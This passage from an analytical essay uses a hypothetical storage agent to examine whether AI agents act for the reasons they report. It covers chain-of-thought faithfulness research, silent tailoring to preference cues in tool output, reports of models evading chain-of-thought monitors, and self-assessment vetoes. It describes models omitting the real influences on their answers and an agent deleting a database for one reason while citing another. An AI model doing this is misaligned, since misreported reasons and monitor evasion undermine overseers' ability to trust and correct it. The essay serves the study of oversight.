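People who disagree about the standard can all accept the figures. Someone who judges outputs as claims can say that the agent's "I can't delete that database" was false or badly supported. Someone who thinks the decision to accept an output is what needs justification can use the figures to decide how far the manager should rely on a refusal. Greenberg, who holds that assertions and other acts are subject to the same norm, can say that the RiskEval models failed to adjust their evidence to the stakes.

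Even a model that followed the optimal rule on every RiskEval question could delete a database without permission, because abstaining when unsure is a different skill from recognising who has the right to decide.

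## Whether a system must act for the reasons it gives

Suppose the storage agent has the owner's permission to delete unused databases and good evidence from the logs that this database is unused. It deletes the database only because of its name, "old_test", but cites the logs in its report.

Philosophers disagree about whether an act is justified when the agent had good reasons for it but didn't act on them. Engineers face a practical version of this problem, because they usually learn an agent's reasons from what it writes, and something else may have produced the act.

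### The right act for the wrong reason

A driver who crosses a junction without noticing the traffic lights obeys the law if they happen to be green, but he still drives recklessly. Fassio (2019) uses cases like this in *Justification, Conformity, and the Norm of Belief* to argue that conforming to a norm isn't enough for justification. There must be sufficient, undefeated reasons for the act, and the person must act for some of them.

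Fassio argues that a justified act is one its agent can defend against any reasonable criticism, and the driver can't cite a green light he never saw. Another argument is that justification comes in degrees, whereas people either conform to a norm or don't. Someone who hits an attacker because she knows he is dangerous seems better justified than someone who hits him out of malice, even if the law permits both blows. Fassio also follows the legal philosopher John Gardner, who thought it pointless to justify an act by citing a reason one didn't act on.

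The legal theorist Paul Robinson disagrees. In a version of his best-known example, a man punches someone he takes for a passing jogger to test his strength, not knowing that the person is about to rob him. Robinson thinks the punch was justified because it prevented a robbery, although the man may be liable for attempting an unjustified assault. Fassio answers that the attempt and the punch are a single act, so we can't condemn one and approve the other.

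Littlejohn (2018), in *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology*, also explains justification as conformity to norms. On his view, an act is justified if it is permitted or right. He can still criticise the reckless driver, because he judges people separately from what they do.

Littlejohn's view seems to suit tools. A smoke alarm is good if it sounds when there is smoke and only then, and nobody asks whether it sounded for a good reason. On this view, engineers should judge the storage agent by its results and reliability.

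An agent's reliability depends on what it bases its decisions on. Suppose 40 of the company's databases have "old" or "test" in their names, and services still use 10 of them. An agent that goes by names would delete all 40, and a quarter of those deletions would be mistakes. An agent that checks complete logs and the scheduler would delete only the 30 unused ones. Both would correctly delete "old_test", so deleting it doesn't by itself show which agent the company has.

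The engineers therefore need to know what actually led the agent to delete "old_test" when they decide whether to let it continue, but not when they decide whether to restore the database from a backup. For that, they need to know only whether anything uses it. If the company added "old" to a name only after the owner had retired the database, the name would be good evidence, and going by it would be reliable. Fassio might still ask whether the agent treated the name as a reason, but the answer seems to matter little for software.

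### Planting a hint

Engineers can test the storage agent by renaming the database, leaving the logs unchanged and running the review again. If the agent no longer deletes the database, the name affected its decision. Reading the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, would be easier, but it works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the steps it describes match the process that produced the answer.

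Researchers often test this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions and followed these steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model changes its answer to the one in the hint.
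4. Check whether the model's reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model changes 100 answers to match the hint and acknowledges the hint in 40 of them, its rate is 40 per cent.

A model might also switch to the hinted answer by chance. With four options, a random change would match the hint one time in three. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

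Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that suggested answers and other biasing features affected models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

Young found that models acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers at higher rates, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 69.7 per cent over 10,276 influenced answers. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4 per cent of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of the time when it was presented as an answer they had given before. A model's size had little to do with its rate.

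These figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge may have accepted more answers as acknowledgments. When Young used a different classifier, which searched for key phrases before asking other models to judge the unclear cases, the average rose to 82.6 per cent. For the professor hint, the rate rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. A model can easily mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion changed its answer.

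Which text people read also matters. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt had told them to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain it. Either way, an engineer who sees only the storage agent's final report may miss reasons in its chain of thought.

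### Hints that arrive through a tool

The storage agent reads the name "old_test" in a tool's output rather than in a user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location matters. They asked 15 open-weight models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and showed them text that revealed the user's leanings, such as a profile or emails. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

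Gema and colleagues then took the answers that matched the user's leanings and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They used only cases in which the model took no firm position when the text about the user was absent. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the text came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's leanings from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated them.

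Telling the models to attribute information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between the two settings for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about following the user's own message.

Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Given a random pair of answers, one tailored and one not, it gave the tailored one a higher score 71 to 73 per cent of the time. When the model could also see the reasoning, that rate rose by only one or two percentage points when the text came from the user, and showed no clear difference when the text came from a tool. A weaker model doing the same task gained two to three percentage points in both settings.

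A database's name is different from a user's political preference, and Gema and colleagues wrote the tool calls instead of letting the models choose them. Still, their experiment is closer to the storage agent's situation than a hint in an exam question is. It gives engineers grounds to be most careful about reasons that an agent could have picked up from files, emails or its own memory.

### When written reasoning is more useful

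A model that doesn't mention a hint in its explanation may still have used the reasons it gives. The storage agent could have relied on both the logs and the name, and either might have been enough on its own. The hint tests detect an omission, but they don't show that the rest of the explanation is false.

Written reasoning also seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this and evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty. If that is right, an agent's account of how it matched thousands of log entries to services may be quite informative, but its account of a guess based on a name may not be, because it could make that guess without writing anything down.

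A correct hint may be the closest match to the "old_test" deletion, because the agent reaches the right result by an unsound method. The LessWrong forum post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that recent models acknowledged incorrect hints more faithfully than correct ones. This suggests that engineers can't assume an agent's explanations are accurate just because its decisions are good, though there were often few examples with correct hints, and many of the newest models show users only a summary of their reasoning.

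Developers have warned that written reasoning may become less useful. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and overall OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts fear that other companies will eventually take Astra's design further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

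### Agents that reject their own conclusions

Developers could also ask an agent to judge its own reasoning and drop any conclusion it finds unjustified. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, calls this rule the veto and argues that it can make an agent worse. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief.

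In Agolli's example, an agent studies a software library's source code and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error. The warning is mistaken this time, though the agent can't tell. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

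The source code is first-order evidence about whether attackers could exploit the function, while the warning is higher-order evidence about whether the agent reasoned well on that question. Some philosophers think a credible warning removes the justification for the belief, even if the warning is misleading. Michael Titelbaum thinks that when the warning is misleading, the agent should keep the belief and give up the mistaken judgment about its reasoning. Others think both can be justified, the belief by the code and the judgment by the warning.

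Agolli thinks the best defence of the veto doesn't require settling that dispute. If warnings are usually right and an agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do better by always giving way than by always holding firm. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar argument about people, who can't normally respond to errors they have failed to detect.

In an AI agent, the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion might use an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound, while the process that assesses the reasoning has no access to that signal. Agolli calls such an agent "dissociated".

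### A thousand warnings

Agolli illustrates the argument with 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. The reasoning was defective in 900 cases and sound in 100. For simplicity, Agolli assumes that the sound conclusions are true and the others false. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping a defective one scores −1, and giving up either kind scores 0.

An agent that gives up every conclusion scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores 100 − 900, or −800. Without a signal, the veto is the better policy. Suppose an internal signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 defective ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present scores 95 − 45, or 50.

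The self-assessment can't see this signal, but it has a fallible check of its own. The cases divide as follows:

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's check | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves the 60 conclusions with a favourable check, of which 40 are sound, and rejects the other 940, of which 60 are sound. It is therefore correct about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions.

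The veto changes the outcome only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. In the 101 such cases, shown in the second row, the self-assessment rejects 57 sound conclusions and 44 defective ones, so applying the veto would reduce the score from 50 to 37. A self-assessment can therefore be very accurate overall but unreliable in the cases where the veto changes the outcome.

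The conflict by itself doesn't show which side is wrong. Agolli also describes an auditing agent that concludes a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, so the agent should give it up. Rewarding an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree wouldn't solve the problem, because the reward could train the self-assessment to approve everything. Agolli wants designers to give the self-assessment access to the signal but let it keep its own checks. The self-assessment should be able to force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if evidence shows that this makes the agent better at separating sound from defective reasoning.

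### Keeping the belief but delaying the act

The self-assessment is still useful in the 101 disputed cases, because 44 of those conclusions are defective, compared with only one of the 39 that it approves and the agent keeps. Suppose the agent can verify a conclusion before reporting it, which subtracts 0.2 from the score and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound. Reporting the disputed conclusions without verification scores 57 − 44, or 13. Verifying them first and reporting only the sound ones scores 57 − 0.2 × 101, or 36.8. For the 39 approved conclusions, verification would lower the score from 37 to 30.2.

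So the agent should keep the disputed conclusions but verify them before reporting them. Agolli holds that a negative self-assessment can give an agent more reason to change what it does than what it believes. It can be a good reason to qualify a report, mark a finding as contested, ask for an independent check or postpone an irreversible act.

The earlier thresholds for the database case lead to the same advice. If "No service uses this database" were one of the disputed conclusions, its probability would be 57/101, or about 0.56. That is slightly better than even, but well below the 0.80 needed for an unqualified report and the 0.90 needed for deletion with a backup. Deleting the database with a backup would have an expected value of about −3.36, compared with 0.46 for opening the job scheduler first, if that settled the question. The agent can still treat the database as probably unused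 while it checks.

For an approved conclusion, the probability would be 38/39, or about 0.97. That is enough for the report and for deletion with a backup, but not for deletion without one. The agent would still need the owner's permission in every case.

### Does the agent have information that its self-assessment lacks?

Agolli's argument against the veto depends on the internal signal, and the evidence for such a signal is indirect. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues, who trained a classifier to detect a model's errors from its internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 for one model on one set of questions, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. Agolli also cites 2025 work by Kumaran and colleagues, in which a model's confidence in its answer predicted whether it would change that answer after contrary advice.

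These results suggest that a model can contain information about its errors that it doesn't fully report, and that its confidence can affect which answers it keeps. Agolli acknowledges that the results concern whether answers are correct, while the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. A model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, as the storage agent did with "old_test". No one has shown that such a signal guides a model after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. The score of 0.74 also suggests that models' self-assessments already reflect some of the information.

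The signal also has to be very good. In the example, it is 19 times as common in sound cases as in defective ones. Suppose it appeared in 10 per cent of defective cases instead of 5 per cent, and the rate doubled equally among the defective conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. Without the veto, the agent would keep 57 sound and 88 defective conclusions from the rejected group, so the veto would raise its score by 31. The veto would also be better on the original figures if keeping a defective conclusion did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as keeping a sound one did good.

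Agolli therefore makes a good case against assuming that the veto always helps, but not a good case for removing it from any existing agent. A company without evidence of a strong signal has more reason to follow the warnings, especially before deleting anything.

Agolli proposes testing for the signal by changing one thing at a time. If researchers alter the signal while the warning stays the same, the agent should change which conclusions it keeps but not how it assesses them. If they leave a strong signal alone and change the evaluator's record, the agent should change its assessment but still keep its conclusion.

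Such tests would also help engineers judge explanations. Suppose two agents keep the same sound conclusion, one because of a reliable signal it can't report and the other because of a database's name. If both cite the logs, an engineer who reads only their explanations can't tell which agent to trust with the next database.
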